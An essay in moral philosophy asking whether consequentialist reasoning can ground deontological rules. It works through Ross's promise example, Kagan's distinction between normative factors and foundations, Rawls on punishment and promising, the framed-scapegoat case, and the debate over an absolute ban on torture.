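# Can consequentialist arguments justify deontological moral claims?

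## What it would take to justify a deontological claim by its consequences

Consequentialists assess acts, rules or motives only by how good their consequences are. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, equate the good with well-being and add up everyone's, giving each person's equal weight. Other consequentialists also count such things as fairness or equality. Yet most people accept moral rules that seem to hold even when breaking them would do more good. They think it wrong to punish an innocent person, or to kill a healthy patient for his organs, even after hearing that doing so would have better consequences. Some philosophers conclude that consequentialism is false. Others have tried to show that these rules are justified by the good they do. Whether they succeed depends partly on what "justify" means, which a small example helps to clarify.

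In *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) imagined that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for B, who was promised nothing. All the other effects of the two acts are equally good. Ross used units only for illustration and did not think anyone could measure good so finely. He thought that the promiser should keep the promise. He thought the same if the extra unit would go to A, because the promiser owes A the particular service he promised, not just as much benefit as he can supply.

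If Ross is right, "keep the promise to A" is a deontological claim, meaning one that requires or forbids an act even when doing otherwise would have better consequences. Such a claim need not be absolute. Ross allowed that a much greater difference in value could justify breaking the promise, and that someone should miss a trivial appointment with a friend to prevent a serious accident. The threshold of a non-absolute prohibition is the amount of good at stake beyond which it gives way. The threshold is low for a trivial appointment, but for torturing an innocent person it may be a thousand lives, which raises the question of why it is not nine hundred or two thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) ranks this problem first among the theoretical difficulties of threshold views. A consequentialist might be able to solve it, since a theory that derived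 a prohibition from the good it does might also derive the point at which the prohibition lapses.

A also has a right in the matter. A right, in the sense relevant here, is a claim that one person holds against another, who owes it to the first to do something or to refrain. Ross wrote that making a promise puts the promiser "in a new relation to one person in particular", and whoever breaks the promise wrongs that person. Some philosophers avoid the word "right" because it has looser uses, but "duty" on its own leaves out the person who is entitled to complain.

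Suppose now that breaking the promise to A is the only way to stop two other people from breaking equally serious promises. Someone who simply wanted as few broken promises as possible would break it. Someone who thinks the promiser must still keep it accepts a constraint, which is a prohibition on doing something to a person that holds even when doing it would prevent more acts of the same kind. The first person's goal, "that there be fewer broken promises", is agent-neutral because it is the same goal for everyone. The second person's goal, "that I keep my promises", is agent-relative because it refers to the person who has it. Philip Pettit, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* quotes, gave the example of promising, where nobody can fully state the reason a promise gives without a pronoun that refers back to the promiser. The entry warns that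 philosophers draw the distinction in several incompatible ways, but they all give much the same result for the promise.

One can agree with Ross about the 1,001 units and still reject the constraint. A person might think a broken promise so bad in itself that one extra unit of good could never make up for it, and for that reason break one promise to prevent two breaches. A constraint is harder for consequentialists to justify than Ross's original case, because they generally take the good to be agent-neutral and would have to derive from it a prohibition that refers to the agent.

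### What makes an act wrong, and how to decide what to do

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is wrong if and only if some available alternative would have had better consequences. In Ross's case, this makes keeping the promise wrong because the alternative would produce one more unit of good. David Cummiskey, writing on consequentialism in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), points out that most consequentialists judge an act by the consequences the agent could expect, so they need not condemn someone who rescues a drowning infant that grows up to be a tyrant. They must still condemn keeping the promise, since the promiser can be as sure of the 1,001 units as of the 1,000.

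Hardly any act-consequentialists want everybody to calculate before every act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) cites a long line of consequentialists, from John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to the present, who rejected case-by-case calculation as a general method. They distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right or wrong whether or not anyone thinks about it, from a decision procedure, which is how a person should decide what to do. Cummiskey compares this to a tennis match, where the aim is to win but the best way to win is to be absorbed in the game and rely on trained habits.

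The entry gives four reasons why calculating each time would do less good than following rules, and all four apply to promises.

1. People often lack detailed information about what their acts would lead to. Nobody who has made a promise knows that the alternative is worth 1,001 units.
2. Getting the information would often cost more than is at stake in the decision, and in Ross's case only one unit is at stake.
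3. People make mistakes in their calculations, above all when the matter is complicated, when they are in a hurry, or when their own interests are involved. Someone who would rather not keep an appointment will find a better use for the afternoon without much trouble.
4. If everyone knew that everyone else was calculating, and was biased towards himself and his family while doing so, people might stop trusting one another to keep promises or to refrain from theft and violence.

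Only the last reason is controversial. D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in such a society; Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. Most philosophers nevertheless accept the conclusion. So act-consequentialists typically advise people to apply rules whose acceptance would produce the best consequences, including the familiar rules against harming the innocent, stealing, lying and breaking promises.

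The consequentialist has his own reasons for telling people to do what Ross says they should do, but this advice doesn't change his criterion of right action. If the promiser follows the rule and keeps his promise to A, he still acts wrongly by the act-consequentialist criterion, because breaking it would have produced one more unit of good. He may have decided in the best way open to him, and blaming him may do no good, but consequentialists treat how to decide and when to blame as separate questions from whether an act is wrong. This position is consistent, but it supports only the conclusion that people had better think of breaking the promise as wrong, whereas Ross claimed that breaking it would be wrong.

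### Factors and foundations

Shelly Kagan's *The Structure of Normative Ethics* (1992) draws a distinction that lets a consequentialist defend the original claim, the one about wrongness, without contradiction. The two views seem to conflict because the consequentialist would hold both that only consequences matter and that a person must keep a promise even when breaking it would have better consequences.

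Kagan gives the example of a woman drowning some way from shore. Rowing out could save her, which counts in favour of doing it. The only boat belongs to someone else, so the rescuer would have to steal it, which counts against. If the woman is the rescuer's wife, he may have a stronger obligation to her than he would to a stranger. Kagan calls such considerations normative factors. They make the act right or wrong, and he is explicit that he is not describing the rescuer's thinking. He sorts the plausible factors into four groups: the goodness of the results; general constraints, such as the one against harming people; special obligations, which arise from a person's own history and include promises; and options, which permit people to pursue their own projects even when that produces less good overall. He leaves out rights because people use the word for constraints, special obligations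 and options, sometimes all at once.

A list of factors leaves open why these factors matter and others do not. Kagan calls an answer to this question a foundational theory. Contractarians answer that the correct rules are the ones rational bargainers would choose under suitable conditions. Ideal observer theorists appeal to what a fully informed and impartially benevolent observer would endorse. A consequentialist can answer that the factors, whatever they are, matter because of their connection with the overall good.

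Consequentialism can therefore be a view about factors or a view about foundations, and a person can hold either without the other. Some contractarians have ended up as utilitarians about factors because they think rational bargainers would choose utilitarianism. The reverse combination, deontology about factors and consequentialism about foundations, is the one that matters for Ross's promise. On this view, the promiser must meet A because he promised, and having promised counts because things go better where it does. The general good explains why promises count, which is a different question from why he must meet A. Kagan concludes that rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules with the best consequences, hold this combination of views.

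Whether a consequentialist foundation yields deontological factors depends on what the theorist evaluates by its consequences, which Kagan calls the evaluative focal point. If it is the individual act, then goodness of results is the only factor, and the promiser should break his word for the extra unit. If it is a rule, the theorist first finds the best rules and then judges the act by whether it conforms to them, so the fact of having promised can be a factor in its own right. Motives and institutions can also be focal points. A consequentialist who wants to defend Ross's verdict therefore has to apply his standard to something other than single acts. He also owes a reason for doing so, because if the good is what finally matters, it is natural to ask why anyone should judge the rule instead of the act.

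Kagan established that the project is coherent, which is a modest achievement. He complained that philosophers almost never work out a foundational theory in detail, and that there is often "little more than a hand or two waved" towards showing that it yields the factors people already accept. His essay shares its title with *The Structure of Normative Ethics & Other Essays in Moral Philosophy* (2025), a collection of his papers from Oxford University Press.

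### Four questions for any such justification

The obvious test is whether the consequentialist theory forbids the same acts as the deontological claim. In principle this is demanding, because a complete theory would also settle what each prohibition covers and how much good must be at stake to override it. Someone could break an appointment to help at a road accident, for example, but not to produce one more unit of good. Philosophers disagree about how much a mismatch should count. Ross treats the moral convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, just as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science, and he thinks a theorist may discard a conviction only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection. Cummiskey replies for the consequentialists, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, that such convictions reflect the norms of a particular culture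 at a particular time and need justification themselves. Kagan lets plausible factors support the theory that yields them, and lets the theory support the factors in turn. This approach seems sensible, and it means a theory can be acceptable despite some disagreement with common opinion about minor promises, but much less about killing.

A theory might forbid all the right acts in ordinary life and still fail to forbid them when they would do more good. Breaking promises usually does harm, which explains why people should usually keep them, but a deontological claim is about the remaining cases, where breaking a promise would do more good. Consequentialists have sometimes denied that such cases exist. They argue that keeping a promise strengthens general confidence in promises by some amount x and breaking it weakens that confidence by some amount y, so the real comparison in Ross's case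 is between 1,000 + x for keeping the promise and 1,001 − y for breaking it, and keeping it does more good. Ross replies by supposing that the immediate good of breaking the promise is 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as one likes. After subtracting the damage y, breaking it still does more good, by z. Indirect effects can change the point at which breaking a promise does more good, but there is always such a point, and beyond it someone who counts only the consequences of the act must say that the promiser should break his word for the sake of z.

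A theory might give the right verdict in every case, including those where breaking the rule would do more good, and still give the wrong explanation of why breaking it is wrong. Ross observed that an ordinary person who keeps a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future", and that usually the promise alone makes the act seem right to him. Kagan's distinction lets the consequentialist agree that the promise makes the act right, and appeal to the general good only to explain why promises have that power. This may not be enough to answer an objection included in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontological ethics, that theories which judge acts by beneficial rules cannot explain why a breach wrongs anyone in particular. When someone breaks a promise, the person he made it to has a complaint that a passer-by lacks, but a rule that is good for society seems to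 give everybody the same complaint.

Counting broken promises among the bad consequences would answer both of these last questions, but only by assuming what the theorist set out to justify. The definition of consequentialism allows this, and with a large enough penalty the theory implies that breaking a promise for one extra unit is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-consequentialism makes the same point about justice and moral rights: "What a theory simply presupposes, it does not explain."

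The last question is whether the justification would survive a change in the facts. The four reasons against case-by-case calculation are that human beings are ignorant, short of time, biased and wary of one another. They would not apply to agents without these traits, and neither would any prohibition that rested on them alone. Ross thought that the duty to keep a promise does not depend on such circumstances. Cummiskey accepts that moral rules depend on them and does not consider this a defect. He thinks that moral principles should give way to better ones as technology and society change, and that we should expect this modest contingency. His reply is more persuasive for some rules than for others. Many people would accept that the rules of property depend on scarcity, but not that the wrongness of killing an innocent person depends on how often the killers miscalculate.

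Philosophers have tried to justify deontological claims by their consequences in several ways. John Rawls proposed that the good done by a practice such as legal punishment or promising justifies the practice, while its rules justify the acts within it. Others assess single acts but include the less visible harms of breaking a rule, chiefly the loss of trust. Mill argued that liberties such as free speech should be nearly absolute because of the good they do in the long run. Rule-consequentialists such as Brad Hooker hold that an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by the rules whose general acceptance or teaching would have the best expected consequences. R. M. Hare combined the act-consequentialist criterion with the advice to follow firm rules in ordinary decisions, a view called two-level consequentialism. Later writers change the goal instead, so that each agent has reason to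 rank an outcome in which she herself kills below one in which other people do. Derek Parfit argued that the principles a Kantian should accept are the rules that would make things go best.

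## Punishing an innocent person, and the legal ban on torture

In 1947 the philosopher E. F. Carritt argued that utilitarians must sometimes approve of hanging an innocent man. He imagined that a very cruel crime becomes common and the police can catch none of the criminals. Hanging an innocent man would frighten off offenders as long as everyone believed him guilty. Carritt conceded that hanging a real criminal would also stop him from repeating the crime, whereas the innocent man was never likely to commit it. Otherwise the hanging would work perfectly as a deterrent, and anyone who thinks punishment is only a means of preventing harm seems bound to accept it.

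The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey later proposed a version of the case involving a sheriff. A riot that will kill hundreds of people is about to break out in a small town, and the sheriff can prevent it only by framing and executing a scapegoat. J. J. C. Smart discusses the case in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his book with Bernard Williams, and gives the usual utilitarian reply that someone might find the sheriff out, and the loss of respect for the law would then do more harm than the riot. McCloskey answered by adding that the sheriff has first-rate evidence that nobody will find out. Lichtenberg (1983), in *The Right, the All Right, and the Good*, mentions another addition, in which the sheriff dies of a heart attack five minutes later, before the act can make him a worse man. The critic can change the story to remove any indirect harm the utilitarian names, much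 as Ross did with the promise.

The teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 18: Rawls, "Two Concepts of Rules"* reduce the problem to three claims that cannot all be true: the state ought to do whatever produces the most welfare, it ought never to punish someone it knows to be innocent, and punishing such a person would sometimes produce the most welfare. A consequentialist who wants to keep the ban on punishing the innocent has to give up or amend one of the other two claims.

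### Legislators, judges and "telishment"

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) applied the utilitarian standard to the institution of punishment instead of to each act of punishing. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing, while utilitarians hold that only the future effects of punishing can justify it. Rawls thought the two sides were answering different questions. If a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, the father will say that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father will talk about protecting good people and letting them sleep in peace.

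A judge looks back at what J did because he has to answer the boy's question about J, while a legislator looks forward to the effects of criminal laws because he has to decide whether to have them, and which ones. Utilitarian reasons can settle everything the legislator decides. But once he has chosen to control crime by laws with penalties, he has chosen a system whose officials must ask, in each case, whether this person broke the law.

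Rawls defines punishment so that a person suffers it only for violating an existing law, after a trial by due process has established the violation. By this definition, nobody can knowingly punish an innocent person, just as nobody can knowingly refund a customer who never paid. Some defenders of utilitarianism have relied on the definition alone, but Rawls did not, because a utilitarian might still have to approve of making innocent people suffer under some other name.

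He therefore asked who "we" are when Carritt writes that utilitarians must think "we are justified" in hanging the man. Whether they are legislators, judges or private citizens, the rules of some institution must give them the authority, and the utilitarian has to ask whether society would be better off with that institution. Rawls called it "telishment". Under its rules, senior judges may stage the trial of a man they know to be innocent, and condemn him, when they think that society would benefit, but only during a wave of similar crimes. They must first consult the police chief, the justice minister and a group of legislators.

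Rawls doubted that anyone could keep these officials in check or tell an authorised deception from an unauthorised one. Citizens who heard of a conviction would not know whether the court had punished the man or telished him, whether to feel sorry for him, or whether the same would happen to them. Telishment would also be a poor way to deter crime. Like prices, penalties give people a reason to avoid some acts and choose others. People can avoid the penalty for robbery by not robbing anyone, but nothing they do will protect them from telishment. Rawls compares it to a market where prices change at random and customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy.

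This argument depends largely on publicity. Carritt's execution deters people because nobody suspects that the person hanged is innocent, and a hanging would deter people less if they knew that their judges sometimes hanged the innocent. Binder and Smith (2000) argue in *Framed* that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarian penal theory, would have objected on similar grounds. They read him as asking how to design a government that can identify the public good, pursue it and be seen to do so, and such a government cannot frame people. They also point out that the critics quote no passage in which the early utilitarians recommended punishing the innocent.

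Rawls claimed only that a utilitarian justification of telishment was "most unlikely", and the considerations he gives make that hard to dispute. On his account, the judge also acquits the man because he did not commit the crime, which is the reason most people would want the judge to have.

### A framing that no rule permits

McCloskey's sheriff, however, frames someone once, illegally, and tells nobody. The townspeople still live under a system without telishment and trust it as much as before. None of the hazards on Rawls's list can arise, because they all come from a standing power that the public knows about. Rawls gave a good reason not to create such a power, but that reason doesn't settle whether the sheriff would do wrong by acting without it.

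Rawls thought that someone acting within a practice must defend what he does by its rules, and may appeal to the general good only when proposing to change them. He supported this mainly with examples of games and promises. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes raise a doubt about the comparison with games. A batter has no reason to ask whether he should have a fourth strike, because the rules of baseball allow three. But an adult at a child's birthday party can sensibly ask whether to throw the ball again. A sheriff can likewise set aside his official role and ask whether to kill an innocent man, since the man dies whether or not the killing counts as punishment.

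So Rawls still needs to give the utilitarian a reason why the best rules should bind the sheriff on the one occasion when breaking them would save hundreds of lives. It is not enough that the rules do a great deal of good, since the sheriff can save the lives and still leave the rules in place for everyone else.

Some utilitarians thought it was a mistake to rely on rules. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, agreed with McCloskey that switching from act- to rule-utilitarianism was an absurd way to answer him, and defended unmodified act-utilitarianism. He considered many of the examples fanciful and thought this made them much less convincing. He added that a theory that never clashed with ordinary moral opinion could not be used to criticise it.

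The complaint about fanciful examples has some merit. People develop their horror of framing in a world where officials misjudge riots and secrets come out, so it is hard to know how far to trust that horror in a story that excludes both. But this only defends utilitarianism against the example. It doesn't help show that framing an innocent man is wrong even when it would do more good, because Sprigge's theory still implies that in such a case the sheriff should frame him.

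McCloskey had remarked that Smart was the only contemporary utilitarian happy to accept that a sheriff should frame an innocent person to save hundreds of lives. Smart replied that he was not happy about it and hoped the situation would never arise. He also thought people would be right to dislike and fear a man who could bring himself to do it, because someone that tough would be dangerous when tempted to act for his own benefit. A utilitarian might therefore prefer that he and the people around him be too squeamish to frame anyone. Smart still held that the sheriff who did it would have acted rightly, and he asked his critics to consider the alternative, in which the sheriff refuses and hundreds of people die in pain.

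Smart's position on the riot looks stronger than it should because hundreds of lives are at stake. As Lichtenberg points out, a moderate deontologist can allow killing one person to save the world and still forbid it to save five, or fifty. A deontologist whose threshold is in the hundreds could therefore agree with Smart about the riot. The disagreement is clearer if the riot would kill only two people, both strangers to the sheriff, and nothing else is at stake. A consistent act-utilitarian must then say that the sheriff should hang one innocent man to save two people, a conclusion that most people who hesitate when hundreds would die would readily reject.

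### The same problem in the legislature

Rawls's division of labour may not prevent the same problem from arising in the legislature. In *Two-Tiered Mixed Theories of Punishment Are Not Safe from the Angry Mob* (forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), Byas supposes that vigilantes will brutally attack blasphemers unless the state makes blasphemy a crime. The police and the army cannot stop the vigilantes, and many soldiers and officers sympathise with them. A law that only fined blasphemers would satisfy enough of the vigilantes to end the danger, so a legislator who considers only consequences should pass it. Everyone convicted would be guilty under the law, but the state would be harming peaceful people because a mob demanded it, which is a large part of what was wrong with framing the scapegoat.

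Rawls argued that utilitarian laws would forbid only acts that would spread terror and alarm if the state tolerated them, and that retributivists would agree that such acts are wrong. The blasphemers in Byas's counterexample cause a lot of alarm but do nothing wrong. The MIT notes make the same objection, using the example of a society that panics over homosexuality.

Byas also discusses Saul Smilansky's argument about standards of proof. Suppose lowering the standard leads courts to convict fifty more innocent people a year, but deters or locks up enough criminals to spare five hundred innocent people from assaults as bad as a prison term. Any given innocent person is safer than before. The law is public, officials have no discretion to frame anyone, and nobody is deceived, so Rawls's objections to telishment hardly apply. Yet the legislature has knowingly caused more innocent people to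 go to prison.

Every legal system convicts some innocent people, and a retributivist who wants any courts at all must accept some rate of error. But he denies that the right rate is simply the one that minimises total harm, and the institutional argument seems unable to support him on this point. It yields a firm rule that no official may condemn a man he knows to be innocent, but the acceptable number of mistaken convictions still depends on what minimises total harm.

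### The ticking bomb

The same kind of argument works better for a rule that is about institutions from the start. The United Nations adopted its Convention against Torture in 1984. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, for purposes such as obtaining information or a confession, by a public official or with an official's consent. Article 2 adds that "no exceptional circumstances whatsoever", including war, the threat of war and public emergency, can justify it. The ban therefore has no threshold. Dissent's *The Debate on Torture* quotes the philosopher Henry Shue's remark that law and custom condemn no other practice so unanimously, except slavery.

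The best-known objection to an absolute ban on torture is a hypothetical case, which *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld 2008) presents in full before arguing against it. The police are holding a man who has hidden a bomb that will kill a number of innocent people, and the number can be made as high as one likes. He won't tell them where the bomb is, and they can find it in time only by torturing him. If they may torture him, or must, then torture is sometimes justified. *Hypothetical Torture in the "War on Terrorism"* (Scheppele 2005) describes the next step, in which anyone who admits that they would torture in this case can no longer claim that they would never torture, and the argument moves on to real policy.

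Many people admit that they would support torture in some cases. Luban (2005), in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb*, cites a November 2001 survey in which 32 per cent of Americans favoured torturing terror suspects. He also quotes the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, who asked many audiences whether they would support non-lethal torture in a ticking-bomb case, and nearly everyone raised a hand.

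In *Why Terrorism Works* (2002), Dershowitz expected officials to torture in such an emergency whatever the law said. If so, the state is choosing between torture that officials carry out in secret and deny, and torture that a judge has authorised in advance on the evidence. He preferred the second, and proposed that interrogators should have to apply for a torture warrant. He thought this would reduce torture, since judges would turn down weak applications and someone would have to answer for the ones they granted.

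This is exactly the kind of proposal Rawls told utilitarians to consider, and it is much better designed than telishment. A named official makes each decision, there is a written record, and the public knows that the power exists and whom it can be used against. Rawls's objections to telishment are therefore not enough to reject it. A consequentialist who wants to keep the Convention as it stands has to show that warrants would have worse consequences.

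### The outcome-based case for having no exceptions

One obvious problem with torture is that interrogators can be mistaken. They need to be right that there is a bomb, that they have the man who knows where it is, that he will tell the truth under torture, that he will tell it in time, and that nothing else would work. If each of these is 70 per cent likely and independent of the others, all five will be true about 17 per cent of the time. In the other 83 per cent of cases, the interrogators will have tortured someone for nothing.

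That isn't enough to justify a complete ban. If the bomb would kill ten thousand people, a 17 per cent chance of saving them is worth 1,700 lives on average, and even one chance in a thousand is worth ten. The figures do show that the reasoning extends far beyond the original story, and a judge who applied it faithfully would grant a great many torture warrants. Someone who counts only lives saved, and who accepts torture when certain, should also accept it on a faint suspicion if the bomb is big enough, and should accept torturing the bomber's child if that would make the bomber talk.

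Shue (2006), in *Torture in Dreamland*, argues that the ticking-bomb story idealises torture by assuming that the captors have the right man, that he answers promptly and truthfully, and that the emergency never recurs. He adds that it leaves out the organisation that would have to exist beforehand. Torturing a determined man quickly and accurately is a skill, if anyone can do it at all, so a state that wants the option must train people, give them practice, find doctors to assist them and keep the unit ready. Luban similarly argues that the story concerns a single act, whereas governments have to decide whether to adopt a practice. He also doubts that judges would restrain the practice, because they live in the same frightened society as everyone else.

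In *A Utilitarian Argument Against Torture Interrogation of Terrorists* (2004), the psychologist Jean Maria Arrigo argued against torture on purely utilitarian grounds. She drew on criminology, organisational theory, the historical record and her own interviews with military professionals, and asked how a torture programme would produce true information. On one model, the prisoner tells the truth to escape the pain, as an animal would flee it. On another, exhaustion and strain leave him unable to keep up a deception. On a third, the interrogators torture a large number of people, most of whom know little, and analysts look for patterns in what they say. Arrigo argued that each model fails overall as a way of fighting terrorism, and that each involves and damages other institutions, including medicine, the police, the courts and the army. Unlike the ticking-bomb story, the third model can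 work only if the state tortures many people who have not planted a bomb.

The history of interrogation programmes gives her some support. In 1987 an Israeli commission under Moshe Landau, a former president of the country's Supreme Court, accepted that interrogators might use "a moderate measure of physical pressure" on terrorism suspects, and it used the ticking bomb case in its reasoning. In 1998 the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing at least 850 people a year, about 85 per cent of the Palestinians it interrogated. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that the service had no legal authority to use these methods. In the United States, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2014 on the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the CIA's "enhanced interrogation techniques". Seven of them produced no intelligence while in CIA custody, and the committee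 concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get information, a conclusion the CIA disputed.

Dershowitz could answer some of this by saying that both cases might show what goes wrong without warrants, since Israeli interrogators did not need a judge's approval for each prisoner and the CIA acted under secret legal opinions. The United States was also a party to the Convention at the time, so a legal ban guarantees little. No state has tried the system he proposed, and nobody can say with much confidence how many warrants its judges would issue. Still, the Israeli figures are what one would expect if permission meant for rare emergencies spreads to routine interrogation. A state that allows no exception loses only the option of torture in a true ticking-bomb case, and such cases are so rare that defenders of torture have trouble finding a clear example. On balance the evidence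 favours the ban, though it is much too weak to justify the certainty with which people usually defend it.

### An absolute law or an absolute moral rule

Arguments for a legal ban on torture may imply little about its morality, as Shue's own earlier position shows. In a 1978 article, he imagined a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear device in Paris, and he could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case just like that one. He nevertheless wanted to keep the existing prohibitions and make torture an international crime. In a passage that Common Dreams (2009) reprints, he called the distance between such invented cases and real ones "further reason" to do so. An interrogator who sincerely thought torture the lesser evil would have to break the law and then justify himself in court. McMahan (2006), in *Torture, Morality, and Law*, likewise thinks that the law should forbid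 torture absolutely even though torture could in principle be morally justified.

The combination is consistent, and the outcome-based case naturally leads to it. The considerations about training, spread and careless judges concern what happens when a state permits its officials to torture. They give no reason against torture by a lone interrogator who has no permission, is certain of his facts and will never do it again, just as Rawls's considerations gave no reason against what the sheriff did. A consequentialist can say that this interrogator acts rightly but that the court should still convict him, because the next interrogator would conclude from an acquittal that the ban has an exception.

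In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, a senior police officer in Frankfurt, Germany, had a subordinate threaten a kidnapper with severe pain to make him reveal where he was keeping an eleven-year-old boy. The man told the police, but the boy was already dead. A German court convicted both officers but gave them only suspended fines, citing their wish to save the child. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights held that the threat had violated an absolute prohibition and that the fines were far too light to deter anyone. However much sympathy Daschner deserves, the European court had the stronger argument if the aim of an absolute law is to stop officials from looking for exceptions.

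A consequentialist might try to argue from the legal ban to a moral rule by appealing to people's attitudes. Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, argues that "the unthinkable" is an important moral category, that disturbing it is dangerous, and that the ticking-bomb story does so by turning a moral choice into a puzzle. This can be read as the consequentialist claim that a society whose members will not even consider torture is safer than one whose members are always working out when to use it. The claim is plausible, resembles Smart's preference for squeamish neighbours, and supports teaching people an absolute rule against torture. But an act-consequentialist who teaches that rule must still think that breaking it would sometimes be right, and rule-consequentialists generally allow their rules to give way to prevent a disaster.

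The legal argument also depends on facts that could change. If interrogators could always identify the right prisoner, and torture reliably produced the truth without spreading to other prisoners, most of the evidence for an exceptionless law would disappear. Many opponents of torture would still oppose it. In the 1978 article, Shue gave a different kind of reason: torture attacks someone who is already defenceless, and a prisoner would be just as defenceless if his interrogators never made mistakes.

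## Keeping a promise that nobody else knows about

Consequentialists should find promising easier to justify than punishment, because its benefits are plainer. People who can rely on one another's word can lend money, divide up work and plan months ahead. It is harder to explain why someone should keep a promise when breaking it would do more good. Skelton's reference entry, *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, retells Ross's case with two farms. Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, which will do 1,000 units of good, and then learns that he could do 1,001 by helping Belinda with hers.

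In 1955 Rawls knew of only one utilitarian, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who had relied on the standard reply that breaking a promise weakens general confidence in promises. Smart (1956) wrote that an act-utilitarian will normally keep a promise because breaking it would weaken faith in promises, but must break it if that would still do more good in total. Ross suspected that utilitarians greatly exaggerate this damage. If Ted goes to Belinda's farm, his neighbours may stop trusting him, but they are unlikely to stop trusting one another.

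Ross also described a promise that someone could break without doing any such damage. Two men are dying together, alone, and one has promised the other to do something before he dies. Rawls used a more realistic version, in which a son makes his dying father a promise about the family estate and nobody else knows of it. Suppose the father wanted his house to go to his own brother, and the son later finds that a hospital could do slightly more good with it.

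The standard reply depends on someone losing confidence in promises when this one is broken. But the father is dead, and no one else knows about the promise. Breaking it might make the son less reliable in future, but in Ross's version the promiser is about to die too, so even that effect disappears. Yet few people would think that the secrecy, which only protects the son from blame, makes his promise any less binding.

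A utilitarian might argue that keeping the promise benefits the father by fulfilling his wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-consequentialism describes a theory of well-being on which fulfilling a person's desire benefits him even if he never learns of it. If that remains true after death, giving the house to the brother does the father some good. But the father would have had the same wish if he had never asked for a promise, so the theory gives the son a reason to respect the wish but no additional reason to keep his promise.

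### Rules that report and rules that define

Rawls thought that both the critics and the defenders had misunderstood what kind of rule "keep your promises" is. They held what he called the summary view of rules, so they missed the distinction he had drawn in discussing punishment, between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it.

On the summary view, people decide each case by asking what would do the most good. Because similar cases recur, they record the usual answer as a rule. In Rawls's example, someone deciding whether to tell a dying patient what his illness is concludes that it would be better not to. After reaching the same conclusion on other occasions, he forms a rule against telling. He could have made each of these decisions without the rule, and he may reconsider it whenever he likes. Such rules are useful only because people are slow and make mistakes, so a society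 of perfectly rational utilitarians would have none. If "keep your promises" were a rule of this kind, Ted could ignore it once he had good evidence about Belinda's harvest.

Rawls's practice view holds that the rule defines the act, and this is surely right. Anyone can run, but nobody can steal a base unless the game of baseball exists. Likewise, saying "I promise" makes a promise only among people who already understand that whoever says it must do what he said. The rule cannot have begun as a summary of experience, because there were no promises before it existed, so nobody could have found that keeping them usually turned out well.

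Rawls then asks what the practice of promising is for. A promiser gives up the freedom to do whatever later seems best, so that other people can rely on him when they make plans. If Ted could excuse himself whenever he found something slightly better to do, Ed could not plan his harvest. A utilitarian therefore has good reason to want a practice in which "it was best on the whole" is no excuse for breaking a promise. Rawls remarks that adults would correct a child who offered this excuse, and that such correction is part of how children learn what a promise is.

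The practice does include other excuses, such as that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences. Someone who misses a trivial appointment to help at an accident can therefore defend himself without claiming a general right to do whatever is best. Ross would also excuse him, but on the ground that a promise creates a "prima facie duty", which settles what to do unless a weightier duty opposes it, and the duty to relieve distress is weightier here. Ross only compares the weights of the duties, whereas Rawls explains why the practice allows the excuse. Promises need to be firm enough to plan around, but people would be reluctant to make them if no disaster could release them. Rawls leaves vague how severe the consequences must be, and he concedes that nobody has codified the rules of promising and that people brought up differently will disagree about which excuses count.

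This is a considerable improvement on the standard reply. It implies that Ted should help Ed and that the son should give the house to his uncle because they promised, which is the reason Ted and the son would give.

### Why the son should stay within the practice

The son can accept all of this and still wonder whether to give the house to the hospital. He knows that doing so would break his promise, and that nobody who understands promising would accept the hospital's greater need as an excuse.

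The comparison with baseball is misleading here. Someone who ignores the rules for stealing a base has not stolen one, but someone who breaks a promise has still made it. The rules that define promising establish that the son made a promise at the bedside, but not whether he should keep it. Even in a game, the definition of a move gives nobody a moral reason to stick to it. Suppose a chess player's opponent offers to give a large sum to charity if the player moves his rook diagonally. That would not be a chess move, but this is hardly a reason to refuse.

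Rawls considered the son in a footnote. As a promiser, the son may not weigh his own case on utilitarian grounds. He might instead take the position of a reformer, who can ask on those grounds whether the practice of promising should have an exception for secret promises. He would find that it should not, because with such an exception nobody could ask for or give a kind of promise that people often want. So as a promiser, he would still have to keep his promise.

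The footnote is right about the exception, because a dying man wants an assurance that will hold when he is no longer there to check. But the son can break his promise secretly without proposing an exception. He can hope that everyone else goes on treating deathbed promises as binding, and dying men will be able to rely on their sons as much as before. Rawls lets him act as a promiser or as a reformer, but he is also just a man deciding what to do with a house. In his article defending act-utilitarianism, Smart counts social institutions among the facts that a utilitarian must consider when estimating consequences. Someone can therefore agree with Rawls about what a promise is and still be an act-consequentialist about whether to keep it.

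Allan (2020) says in *John Rawls* that the practice view frees utilitarians from duplicity, because they no longer have to recommend one rule in public and follow another in private. But, as with the sheriff who secretly framed a man, the rule's usefulness does not show that breaking it in private is wrong.

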